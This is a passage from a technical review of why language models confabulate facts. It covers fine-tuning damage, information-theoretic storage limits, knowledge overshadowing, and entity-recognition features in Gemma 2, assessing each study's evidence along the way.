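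Earlier work described in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also found that newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts. That looks more like the common shift than like confusion between similar entities.

Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, looked for sparse-autoencoder features linked to the damage. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on seven mixtures, ranging from no unknown facts to only unknown facts. They then selected features whose activity rose or fell steadily with the share of unknown facts, and steered the most damaged version of each model with one feature at a time.

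| Model | Accuracy after training on unknown facts only | With the best single feature steered | After training on known facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 15.7% | 21.9% | 31.9% |

Steering one feature closed between a fifth and two fifths of the gap. The model trained on known facts could also recall 72% to 87% of the recovered facts, depending on the feature, so steering seems to restore access to stored knowledge. Steering features that had not changed during fine-tuning mostly lowered accuracy.

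Dimakopoulos and colleagues note that this doesn't establish how the forgetting happened. The best steering strengths pushed features well past their level in the undamaged model, so steering may have compensated for the damage without reversing it. The researchers also did not vary the overlap between features, which a test of interference would require.

The damage from fine-tuning also depends on the training method. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers it produces itself. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the new task faster but disrupted more of the model's existing circuits and caused more forgetting.

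*Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes the theory closest to the interference hypothesis. It starts from the 2022 toy model, in which features can overlap with little interference as long as they are rarely active together. Pretraining text is varied enough to keep most features apart. A narrow fine-tuning set repeatedly activates the same few features together, which, according to the theory, makes their directions merge. When the model processes general text again, the merged features interfere and can make it predict the wrong next word.

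Chen and colleagues designed a training loss to limit this effect. It outperformed existing methods on 14 tasks across three model families, both at learning the task and at preserving general abilities. But the theory assumes that each feature has a separate set of idealised weights, and it concerns general abilities such as arithmetic and coding, not particular facts. Like self-distillation, the loss works by limiting changes in how the model ranks competing words, so it could succeed even if the features had never merged.

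## Errors from limited storage capacity

Limited capacity can't explain why a model forgets Milan's country after learning about Bergadena, since the same model learned a million random identifiers and forgot very little. Pretraining gives a model far more to store. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) compares an 8-billion-parameter model, which takes up about 32 gigabytes on disk, with its training text of about 7 terabytes. Much of that text is repetitive, but the model still can't keep all of it.

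A model may not know a fact because it never saw the fact, or because it saw the fact but stored it too coarsely to recover the answer. More training text would fix the first problem but could make the second worse. In *The Cost of Compression*, Wang, Xu and Guo (2026) derive a lower limit on errors that separates the two.

### The coverage-compression bound

Suppose there are *N* possible questions, each with one of *K* possible answers, chosen at random so that no answer gives a clue to any other. A model sees the answers to *M* of the questions in training and stores what it learned in at most *B* bits of memory. It must then answer questions drawn evenly from all *N*. Its share of wrong answers is at least

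error ≥ (*M*/*N*) δ(*B*/*M*) + (1 − *M*/*N*)(1 − 1/*K*)

Here δ(*r*) is the smallest share of seen facts that a model can get wrong with *r* bits of memory for each. The first term is the error from coarse storage, and the second is from missing coverage.

The second term covers unseen questions. Nothing in training bears on them, so the model can only guess, and a guess is wrong with probability 1 − 1/*K*.

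The first term comes from a counting argument. The answers to the seen questions form a list of length *M*, and there are *K*^*M* possible lists. A memory of *B* bits has 2^*B* possible states, and each state can reproduce only one list. If *B* is too small, each reproduced list has to stand for many true ones. Suppose we tolerate errors in a share *D* of the positions. A reproduced list can then stand for every true list that differs from it in that share of positions, and there are about 2^(*M*[*h*(*D*) + *D* log₂(*K* − 1)]) of those. The *h*(*D*) part counts the ways to choose the wrong positions, and the rest counts the ways to fill them with other answers. For the 2^*B* reproduced lists to cover all the true ones, the memory per fact must be at least

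*r* = log₂ *K* − *h*(*D*) − *D* log₂(*K* − 1), where *h*(*D*) = −*D* log₂ *D* − (1 − *D*) log₂(1 − *D*)

Solving this for *D* gives δ(*r*). The formal proof replaces the counting with a limit on how much information the memory can carry about the answers. Wang and colleagues also show that an ideal code can come arbitrarily close to the bound when *M* is large.

### An example with ten answers

If every answer is a digit from 0 to 9, perfect recall costs log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits per fact. With only 2 bits per fact, *h*(*D*) + *D* log₂ 9 has to make up the missing 1.32 bits, which happens when *D* is about 0.19. So at least 19% of the answers to seen questions will be wrong. If the model saw half of all the questions, the limit on its total error is

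0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.90 ≈ 0.55

or about 55%, most of it from questions it never saw.

Reaching a 19% error rate requires an efficient code that stores all the answers jointly. A model that stored 60% of the seen facts perfectly and guessed the rest would use the same amount of memory but get 36% of the seen facts wrong.

The two kinds of error can also move in opposite directions. In one calculation by Wang and colleagues, a model has 160 bits of memory and faces 5,000 possible questions. When the number of seen facts rises from 50 to 500, the minimum error on seen facts rises from 1% to 65%, but the total error falls from 89.1% to 87.5%. More facts need not raise an ideal learner's total error, because it can ignore some of them.

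### How many bits a parameter can store

To apply the bound to a real model, we need to know how many bits it can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and calculated the minimum number of bits a model must store to reproduce the biographies as accurately as theirs did. The result was about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times.

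Morris and colleagues trained models on sequences of random tokens, which a model can only memorise. If a trained model gives a sequence a higher probability than chance, it can be used to compress that sequence, and the number of bits saved measures how much the model has memorised. As they enlarged the dataset, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This is a lower limit on capacity, because training may not find the best use of the weights.

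Three newer studies show how much such figures depend on what one counts. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) found that the width a small transformer needs to memorise random facts grows only with the logarithm of their number. One model memorised 49,920 facts with only 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table, which stores a vector for each entity. But the table contained 99% of the model's parameters, and counting those brings the figure back to about 2 bits per parameter. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) applied the random-token method to adapters, the weights that LoRA adds to a model. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) trained adapters to recognise 10,000 book or identity numbers and obtained much lower figures.

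| Study | Material | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 2 (1,000 exposures), 1 (100 exposures) |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 3.51 (16-bit weights), 3.83 (32-bit weights) |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, 1,560 or more | 2.04–2.19 |
| Tan and colleagues, whole small model | Random tokens | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters on the same model | Random tokens | 2.0–3.4 |
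| Guo and Li, adapters | Book and identity numbers | 0.17–0.27 |

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. Well-known facts should therefore fit easily, but training may not store rare facts even if there is room. In their experiments, models stored 20 times less useful knowledge when seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, even though each useful fact still appeared 100 times. Adding a special token to the start of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two. Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) also found, in *Cram Less to Fit More*, that when the training facts contain more information than a model can hold, the model recalls fewer facts than its capacity would allow. The shortfall is worse when some facts are much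 more common than others, as they are in ordinary text.

### Adding facts to language models

Wang and colleagues looked for the two kinds of error in four open models. They invented entities with random names, assigned each a random digit, and trained LoRA adapters on 512 to 28,672 of these facts. LoRA changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices. The adapter's rank is the dimension these matrices share, so a higher rank means more trainable weights. The table shows Qwen3-8B's error rate on the facts it was trained on. Random guessing would give an error rate of 90%.

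| Adapter rank | 512 facts | 2,048 facts | 8,192 facts | 28,672 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.2% | 11.8% | 70.4% | 88.4% |
| 16 | 3.2% | 4.7% | 38.2% | 86.2% |
| 64 | 2.1% | 3.0% | 10.5% | 71.2% |

The other models showed the same pattern at rank 16. With 8,192 facts, the error was 29.1% for Qwen3-32B, 33.4% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 43.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. On entities absent from training, the DeepSeek model was wrong 89% to 90% of the time at every load, as expected from guessing. With 512 facts, its error on facts seen in training was 3.5% for direct questions and 15.2% for paraphrases.

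In another condition, each independent answer determined the answers to ten questions. With 8,192 questions, the error was 9.1%, compared with 44.7% when every answer was independent. The error therefore depends on how many independent facts a model has to learn, as the theory predicts.

These results clearly separate seen facts from unseen ones, but they are much weaker evidence that the adapters ran out of capacity. The answers to 28,672 questions contain about 95,000 bits. Given the dimensions of Qwen3-8B, its rank-4 adapter has about 3.1 million trainable parameters, so storing every answer would take only 0.03 bits per parameter. Even at the lowest rate in the table of estimates, 0.17 bits per parameter, the adapter could hold more than five times as much. Qwen3-8B was also trained on each fact only about 20 times, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li needed 1,000 exposures to reach 2 bits per parameter.

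If the model knows some answers and guesses the rest, the number it knows is *M*(1 − error/0.9). At rank 16, that is about 490, 1,940, 4,700 and 1,200 facts for the four loads. The number should have levelled off if the adapter had simply filled up, but it fell by about three quarters between the last two loads, although the model saw each fact equally often. Storage interference could cause such a fall, and so could a training procedure that works badly with many facts. The experiment does not separate these explanations, because Wang and colleagues did not vary how similar the entities were.

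Wang and colleagues treat rank only as a proxy for memory. Their adapters changed only attention matrices, which seem to be a poor place to store facts. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tan and colleagues measured 0.53 bits per parameter for an adapter on the attention matrices and 2.27 for one of similar size on the MLPs. Their measurements on a smaller model were also 14% to 34% lower after 16,000 training steps than after 256,000. Quadrupling the rank gives a model more memory, but not necessarily four times as much. Tan and colleagues found that higher ranks stored more per parameter, whereas *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports that lower ranks can be more efficient.

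### Wrong answers and abstentions

Limited storage does not by itself force a model to confabulate, because the bound counts both confident and hesitant errors and assumes that the model answers every question. If the model in the ten-answer example could abstain, it could decline the unseen half of the questions and be wrong on 19% of the rest. Or it could use all its memory for 60% of the seen facts, answer only those, and make no errors.

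However, this assumes that the model can tell which questions it has seen without using any memory. Wang and colleagues call this free addressing. They also give a version of the bound that includes the memory needed to store a complete list of the seen questions. In the example, that list would take about 2 bits per seen fact, which is all the available memory.

A model can store answers without such a list, though. For example, a memory could consist of a row of cells, each containing a digit, and a fixed rule that assigns several cells to every possible question. The answer is the last digit of the sum of those cells. With somewhat more cells than facts, one can usually choose the digits so that every seen question gets the right answer. But the rule also produces a digit for every unseen question, and nothing marks that digit as a guess, so the memory confabulates about everything it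 wasn't taught.

Guo and Li calculate the minimum memory a model needs to distinguish the facts it has learned from false statements, when true facts are rare among plausible statements. To accept every fact and only a share *q* of the false statements, the model needs at least log₂(1/*q*) bits per fact. Accepting only one false statement in 100 takes at least 6.6 bits per fact, twice as many as storing a decimal digit. With less memory, the model has to accept more false statements or reject some facts.

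They also found that, in theory, a model with limited storage that is scored on its stated probabilities under the usual training loss does best by giving every fact the same high confidence, most false statements zero, and the remaining false statements the same confidence as the facts. No confidence threshold could then remove those false statements without removing the facts too. When Guo and Li trained small transformers on random strings, some false strings received scores as high as the true ones, though the scores were more spread out than in the theory.

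A shortage of memory could therefore cause recognition errors as well as wrong answers. This result concerns judging statements, whereas a language model usually has to produce an answer. It also describes the errors a model would make if it used limited memory as well as possible, and a trained model may make different ones.

### Capacity and interference

The proof of the coverage-compression bound uses only the number of memory states, so the bound is the same whether the feature directions are perpendicular or overlap heavily. Reducing interference could bring a model closer to the bound but not past it.

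Overlap can also cause errors long before a model reaches its storage capacity, as seems to have happened with Bergadena and Milan. An error about a fact in the training data therefore doesn't by itself show that the model lacked capacity.

Near the capacity limit, the two explanations can describe the same error. In the row of cells, each cell helps to store several facts, which is harmless as long as there are enough cells. Once there are too many facts, no choice of digits stores them all correctly, and correcting one answer makes another wrong. The shortage then causes errors through the shared storage. A model could also run out of room without interference, by leaving some facts out and keeping the others intact.

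Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tried to connect capacity and interference in deployed models. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored how accurate the references were. Their main analysis covers 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, and fits the formula

quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ)

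where *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The constants α, β and γ come from the fit. Size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in quality.

Smith and colleagues interpret this pattern as a signal competing with noise. Facts that appear more often in training have a stronger signal, and larger models have more dimensions, so overlap causes less interference. But the same pattern would appear if larger models could store more facts and stored common ones first. Smith and colleagues did not measure the overlap between features, and they accept that their data fit the interference account but don't rule out others.

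## When a famous entity replaces a rare one

When a language model gives a wrong answer about an obscure person, the answer is often one that would be right for somebody famous. A shortage of memory could explain why the model lacks the right answer, but not why it gives the famous person's instead. Of all confabulations, these look most like interference between features. If the representations of the two people overlap, a later layer could process the obscure person as the famous one. But a model could make the same mistake without any overlap, because it has learned, correctly, that the famous name usually appears with words like those in the question.

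### Elon Ganor and Elon Musk

*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was given a prompt about Elon Ganor, who is much less famous than Elon Musk, and answered as if it were about Musk. According to the paper, "Elon" and "tech" together triggered an association with Musk strong enough to overpower the processing needed to use the full name.

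Their method combines several existing tools:

1. Find the parts of the model that most affect its answer, and the concepts they represent.
2. Copy activations into another run of the model, which is called patching, to measure how far the represented meaning has drifted.
3. Identify the words in the prompt that trigger the error.
4. Combine the results into a network for each layer, in which concepts are nodes and the strength of each link is a number.

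Distributional Semantics Strength (DSS), a score computed from the network, is the total strength of the correct pathways divided by the total strength of all active pathways. If the links leading to Ganor had a strength of 2 and those leading to Musk a strength of 6, the score would be 2/8, or 0.25.

Tracking this score from layer to layer divides an error into three stages. At the onset layer, a wrong association starts to compete with the correct one. At the inversion point, the wrong association becomes stronger. At the commitment layer, the correct pathway has collapsed and the wrong one has stabilised. The published example of these stages uses an ambiguous word, not Ganor. In a Qwen 3 model, the concept of money began to compete with the correct river context at layer 15, and the error had reached the commitment stage by layer 28.

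Models with a lower average DSS tended to hallucinate more often (correlation −0.863). Bhatia and colleagues also scored how faithfully different methods explain a model's errors. Their own method averaged 0.71 on four models with up to about 1 billion parameters, and the best other method averaged 0.59.

The correlation is less informative than it looks. The strengths in the network are supposed to determine the model's output probabilities, so a low DSS means little more than that the model favours the wrong answer. Many of the test questions, such as whether a trunk in a forest is a car part, also involve misreading a prompt rather than recalling a fact. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not causally isolated the two pathways, and call their account a testable hypothesis.

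Most importantly for the interference hypothesis, the links measure how strongly one concept leads to another, not the angle between two feature directions, so a strong link from "Elon" to Musk could come from interference or from an association learned in training. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the errors to the model's architecture, but they also describe the dominant pathway as relying on "strong statistical co-occurrences", which come from the training text.

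### Knowledge overshadowing

A model asked for a famous singer in North Korea answered "Kim Jong Un". *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of common knowledge suppressing rarer knowledge. The same group had named this effect in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024). "North Korea" dominated the answer and "singer" had too little influence. Similarly, a Qwen model gave Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, as a famous African researcher in machine learning.

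Researchers studied the effect under controlled conditions by training models from scratch on sentences made of random tokens. Each test used two sets of statements that shared part of their wording. The popular and rare sets had different answers, and only a short distinctive part of each statement showed which answer was right. In a natural-language version, used for fine-tuning, a model might see five events located in Dubai and one in Istanbul. Overshadowing occurs when the model places the Istanbul event in Dubai.

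They measured this with a relative rate:

*R* = (probability of the popular answer to a rare question) / (probability of the popular answer to a popular question)

If a model answers "Dubai" for 90% of the Dubai events and 45% of the Istanbul events, *R* is 0.5. The researchers varied three factors:

| Factor | Definition | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Relative popularity | Popular statements per rare statement | 2 to 100 |
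| Relative length | Length of the whole prompt divided by the length of its distinctive part | 1 to 100 |
| Model size | Number of parameters | 160 million to 13 billion |

*R* rose linearly with the logarithm of each, so going from a ratio of 2:1 to 10:1 raises the rate as much as going from 20:1 to 100:1. Lines fitted to the random-token experiments also predicted the rates in models fine-tuned on natural language, with an average relative error of 8.0%.

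The effect of popularity is what a learned association would produce. The effect of length is harder to interpret, because prompts that share more of their wording probably also have more similar activations. As a rough illustration, suppose the model represents a prompt as the average of its tokens' vectors, all perpendicular and of equal length. Two prompts that differ in one token out of five would have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and two that differ in one out of 100 would have 0.99. Longer shared wording would then strengthen both the learned association and the overlap between activations. Zhang and colleagues did not examine the models' internal representations. A follow-up, *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025), traces the competition through attention heads, which shows where the two pathways compete but not why the wrong one is strong.

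Zhang and colleagues also recovered some of the suppressed answers. They removed the neglected word from the prompt, recorded which answers the model then favoured, and subtracted those preferences from its original ones. This raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on questions about when events happened from 41.4% to 65.0%, so the neglected word must still have had some influence on the model. But the subtraction removes whatever the other words contribute, so it would work whether interference or a learned association had suppressed the answers.

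### What training favours

Learned associations and interference can both shift an answer towards a neighbouring entity. Training strengthens a learned association because it usually lowers the model's loss. Interference is a by-product of how the model stores its features, and training did not favour it.

Suppose that in 1,000 passages about a technology founder called Elon, the surname is Musk 999 times and Ganor once. A model that gave 1,000 surnames equal probability would have an average loss of 6.9 on this word, using natural logarithms. A model that always gave Musk a probability of 99.9% and Ganor 0.1% would have an average loss of 0.008. It would still do badly on the Ganor passage, but learning that exception could lower its average loss by at most 0.008. Training therefore pushes a model much harder to learn the association than to correct it.

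If overlap with Musk's features caused the error instead, removing the overlap would leave the loss on ordinary text unchanged or improve it. Researchers could test this by deleting the connection responsible for a false answer and measuring the loss on a large sample of text, which follows one of the proposed definitions of interference weights. No one appears to have run this test on an error in which a famous entity replaced a rare one.

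Accidental overlap also doesn't obviously explain why the substitute is famous or from the same field. Ganor's features could just as easily lie close to those of a chemist or a village. But later layers might filter out such implausible candidates, and slight interference might be enough to produce a famous name, so the remaining errors could look like associations.

A model can store a learned association as overlap between features, as the toy network did with "December" and "Christmas". The tests below can therefore distinguish learned associations from accidental overlap, but not from overlap that training favoured.

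### Does the error follow the data or the overlap?

The best evidence that such errors follow the training text comes from *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025). In one example, a prompt describes a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". The model continues with Elton John, who is English, although Elvis Crespo would fit. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* treats each group of words in a prompt as a cue that multiplies the probability of an answer. To use invented figures, if "successful singer" and "El" make Elton John 20 times as likely, "born in New York" makes Elvis Crespo 3 times as likely, and the two names are otherwise equally likely, the model favors Elton John by 20 to 3. Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King*, for which Elton John wrote songs, made the model more likely to name Elton John.

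Sun and colleagues looked for the cues behind an error by searching for the words that most reliably reproduced it when the rest of the prompt changed. When given the web address of one research paper, GPT-4o described a much more famous paper about the Adam training algorithm. It still named Adam when the researchers kept only parts of the address and surrounded them with unrelated words.

Sun and colleagues then studied OLMo-7B, whose training text is public. For each cue, they calculated how often documents containing it also contained the false answer. This frequency correlated at 0.72 with how reliably the cue reproduced the error. Their theory of how a transformer stores these cues assumes that the cues' directions are nearly perpendicular, so the errors it describes can occur without interference. But the tests covered many kinds of error, including invented code packages and wrong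 claims about prime numbers, and the researchers did not compare how well co-occurrence and overlap predict errors.

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people and varied the probability that a person's surname determined attributes such as birthplace. As this probability rose, models more often gave unfamiliar people the attributes that matched their surnames, and these errors became harder to detect from the models' confidence. Training the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective.

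The models also became less accurate about familiar people, but the association had not simply overwritten what they had learned. A closer analysis of one model found almost no false answers about these people. The model had mostly started to answer "I don't know" instead. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that common statements could override rare ones from the same training set. Exposure may explain the difference, since Wang and colleagues described each familiar person in 50 different ways.

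Wang and colleagues also tested deployed models, including GPT-5, on factual questions. The models were more confident, and more consistent over ten attempts, when the entities in the question and in their answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. The researchers report that this held even for wrong answers. For example, when asked which academic society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, one model named the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the correct answer, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

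On a measure of how often two terms share articles, "computer scientist" scored 0.0785 with the ACM and 0.0099 with the Academy. Wang and colleagues conclude that the general association overrode the specific fact about Adve. But her name also scored higher with the ACM (0.0006 compared with 0.0002), so the specific association also favored the wrong answer.

Evidence for the other half of the test is missing. Kaplan and colleagues varied the overlap between invented and real city names, but they measured forgetting, not whether one entity's answer replaced another's. A suitable experiment would compare pairs of entities that appear together equally often in the training text but whose representations overlap by different amounts. OLMo's public data would make this possible, but no study appears to have tried it.

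### Does the error recur across training runs?

Errors from a learned association should recur across training runs, but overlap between features can also recur when the data shapes it. Errors from accidental overlap should not recur. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* trained ten small classifiers in each of several conditions and compared the angles between their features. When the inputs for different classes were independent, these angles correlated at about 0.17 between classifiers. When all the classes were correlated, the figure rose to between 0.80 and 0.92.

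A confident error that appears in only one training run would be good evidence against a learned association. But interference may well cause errors about real people, places and works that recur across runs, because these entities are not independent of each other in training text.

No study appears to have checked whether the same famous entity replaces the same rare one in several runs of an otherwise identical model. Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment five times but reported only averages. The nearest results compare different models. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined parts of software packages that language models made up when writing in the programming language Rust. Of the invented modules, 55% came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the other invented items. Models from different developers are unlikely to share the same accidental overlaps, so the shared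 inventions probably come from similar training data. The unshared ones could come from overlap, differences in data or guessing.

### Does the error shrink with width?

Accidental overlap should decrease as models get wider, but in the existing results larger models do no better. Zhang and colleagues found more overshadowing in larger models, and suggest that larger models generalise common patterns more strongly. Wang and colleagues found that increasing size from about 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not reduce the damage from surname associations. The width of their models rose from 704 to 1,600, which should cut the average squared overlap between random directions by more than half. If accidental overlap had caused most of the damage, the larger models should have done noticeably better.

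These results show that a planted association can persist in wider models. They are weaker evidence about errors in ordinary models, where nobody deliberately introduced the cause. Neither study varied width alone, since the larger models also had more layers, and Zhang and colleagues compared models from several families.

Overlap that training favours need not shrink as a network gets wider, either. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, related words formed clear clusters in a network with 200 dimensions and weaker ones in a network with 800. Adding weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, brought the clusters back at 800 dimensions. Giving each of 10,000 words its own direction of length one requires a total squared weight of about 10,000. A network that relies on the correlations between words can use a total close to its number of dimensions, so weight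 decay favours keeping related words close together.

Wang and colleagues trained their models without weight decay, so weight decay can't explain why the models' errors persisted. Most large language models are trained with it. If an error persists in wider versions of these models, that is evidence against accidental overlap as the cause, but the error may still come from an association that the model stores as overlap between related entities.

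## Entity-recognition features in Gemma 2

A model that confuses Elon Ganor with Elon Musk could still decline to answer if it had a representation of whether it knows a name, separate from its answer to any particular question. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looks for such a representation in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. Several later studies test or extend its findings.

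### Directions for known and unknown names

The researchers took 34,734 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata. They had the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B complete sentences about each one, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest. The labels therefore depend on what the model can recall rather than on the entity's fame. Some labels may be wrong, because a model can guess a fact about a name it doesn't know or miss the tested facts about one it does.

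To find features, they used Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 2. They recorded which autoencoder features were active at the last token of each name, and gave each feature a separation score:

separation score = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

To score features for unknown names, the researchers subtracted the share of known entities that activated a feature from the share of unknown ones. A feature active on 60% of unknown players and 10% of known ones would score 0.5 for players. For features of known names, they reversed the subtraction. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four entity types, so a feature that worked only for films would rank low, and excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens. The top feature in each ranking supplied the unknown-entity direction and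 the known-entity direction.

The unknown-entity feature responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", and the known-entity feature responded to the real versions of these names. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature was active for 53% of 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff, and the known-entity feature for 6%. In ordinary web text, the correlation with the probability of the current token was 0.07 for the known-entity feature and zero for the unknown-entity feature, so neither simply tracks how predictable a word is.

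A transformer processes text from left to right, so at the end of "12 Angry Men" it has no information about which fact the sentence will require. The two features must therefore respond to the name, not to whether a particular answer is available. This would allow errors like the one about Karpathy's papers.

### Steering towards abstaining or answering

Google fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 2 partly on examples that encourage it to decline questions it can't answer. Ferrando and colleagues asked this version 100 questions about unknown entities and counted how often it used stock phrases, such as saying it had no access to real-time information. They steered the model at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the question, and compared the results with those from steering along ten random autoencoder features.

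Adding the unknown-entity direction made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly every question for all four types of entity. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction slightly lowered the number of refusals. In one case, the model had declined to say anything about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but invented an answer after steering.

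The researchers also removed the unknown-entity direction by changing every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along that direction. Refusals fell sharply. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B, where adding the known-entity direction did not reduce refusals.

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) repeated the main experiment on Gemma 2 2B with 400 questions. Steering towards "unknown" raised abstention from 33% to 79%, as judged by a language model. The original method of matching phrases would have put abstention after steering at 92%, so the effect is real but somewhat smaller than it first appeared.

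The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not gone through the fine-tuning that encourages refusals. Since their directions still affect refusals in the chat model, Ferrando and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning reused a recognition signal from pretraining. If so, a recognition error could begin in pretraining but affect refusals only after fine-tuning links them to that signal.

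### Attention to the name

The same directions also affect how the model recalls facts. In Gemma 2, as in the older models that Geva and colleagues studied, attention heads in the upper layers extract attributes from the vector at the end of a name. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one head extracts "Clippers" and "Raptors". These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering towards "unknown" reduced their attention to known names, and steering towards "known" increased their attention to unknown names.

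The researchers compared each direction with ten random autoencoder features on 100 prompts to check whether other features would have the same effect. The table shows how many of the ten comparisons found a significant difference of the expected sign.

| Model | Known-entity direction raises attention | Unknown-entity direction lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
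| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The exception may say little about Gemma 2 9B in general, because its second-ranked unknown-entity feature passed nine of the ten tests.

Recognition could therefore influence both steps of a confabulation. If an unfamiliar name registers as known, the model is less likely to abstain, and its attention heads extract more from a vector that may contain only loosely associated attributes.

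### Does the model normally use these directions?

Steering can show that a direction changes behaviour, but not that the model relies on it in ordinary use. The steering vectors in the refusal experiments were about twice as long as the activation vectors they were added to. Che and Li found that this raised the unknown-entity feature's activation to about 118, compared with a maximum of 32 across 400 questions without steering.

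They then set the feature's value at the last token of the name. At 15.5, which is high but within the feature's natural range, abstention was 38.5%, compared with 37.0% without any change, a difference well within the margin of error. Abstention rose clearly, to 49.0%, only at 118, which is far outside that range.

In another test, they paired questions about known and unknown entities and copied a feature's value from one question to the other. If the feature fully controlled abstention, copying its value from the unknown entity to the known one would make the model abstain as often as it normally does on unknown entities, and the reverse copy would make it answer as often as it normally does on known ones. The table gives the share of the normal difference in abstention between known and unknown entities that each copy accounted for. The last two rows use a direction computed without an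 autoencoder, by subtracting the average activation for unknown names from the average for known names.

| What was copied | Into questions about known names | Into questions about unknown names |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Difference of averages, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Difference of averages, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

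None of the four results for single features differed clearly from zero. The cruder directions worked much better, though not consistently. So recognition seems to influence abstention at natural strengths, but a single autoencoder feature accounts for little of this effect.

Gemma 2 2B's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher when questions used an entity's common name instead of a rare one, for example "Battlefield Play4Free" instead of "BFP4F". Copying the whole activation vector from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 points of that gain, but copying only the known-entity feature recovered none of it.

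These tests may understate the role of the two features because they changed each one at only a single position. When Che and Li removed a separate direction for refusing instructions, refusals fell by 5 points with removal at one position and by 45 points with removal everywhere. Ferrando and colleagues removed the unknown-entity direction everywhere, so their result is still evidence that the model uses it somewhere, but it doesn't show which of the direction's effects matter.

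Strong steering also creates interference. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so an unrelated direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the steering direction. A steering vector of length 400 would change the value along that unrelated direction by about 8, roughly half of a high natural value for the unknown-entity feature. The change would be larger along directions that overlap more. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a cosine of 0.12 between a direction that detects invented entities and one that produces refusals. At that cosine, the same steering would add 48 along the refusal direction. Some of the refusals could therefore come directly from this overlap and not from a process that uses entity recognition.

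### How far to trust the autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder always returns a dictionary of directions, whether or not the model uses them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, but still explained about 71% of the variation in the data. A feature for a rare property could easily be missing from such a dictionary.

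The researchers then trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, the smaller of the models that Ferrando and colleagues studied. In one version, they kept every direction close to its random starting point (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). The table compares this nearly random dictionary with a fully trained one.

| Test | Fully trained | Nearly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
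| Predicting when a feature is active from a description of it | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying a concept from a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
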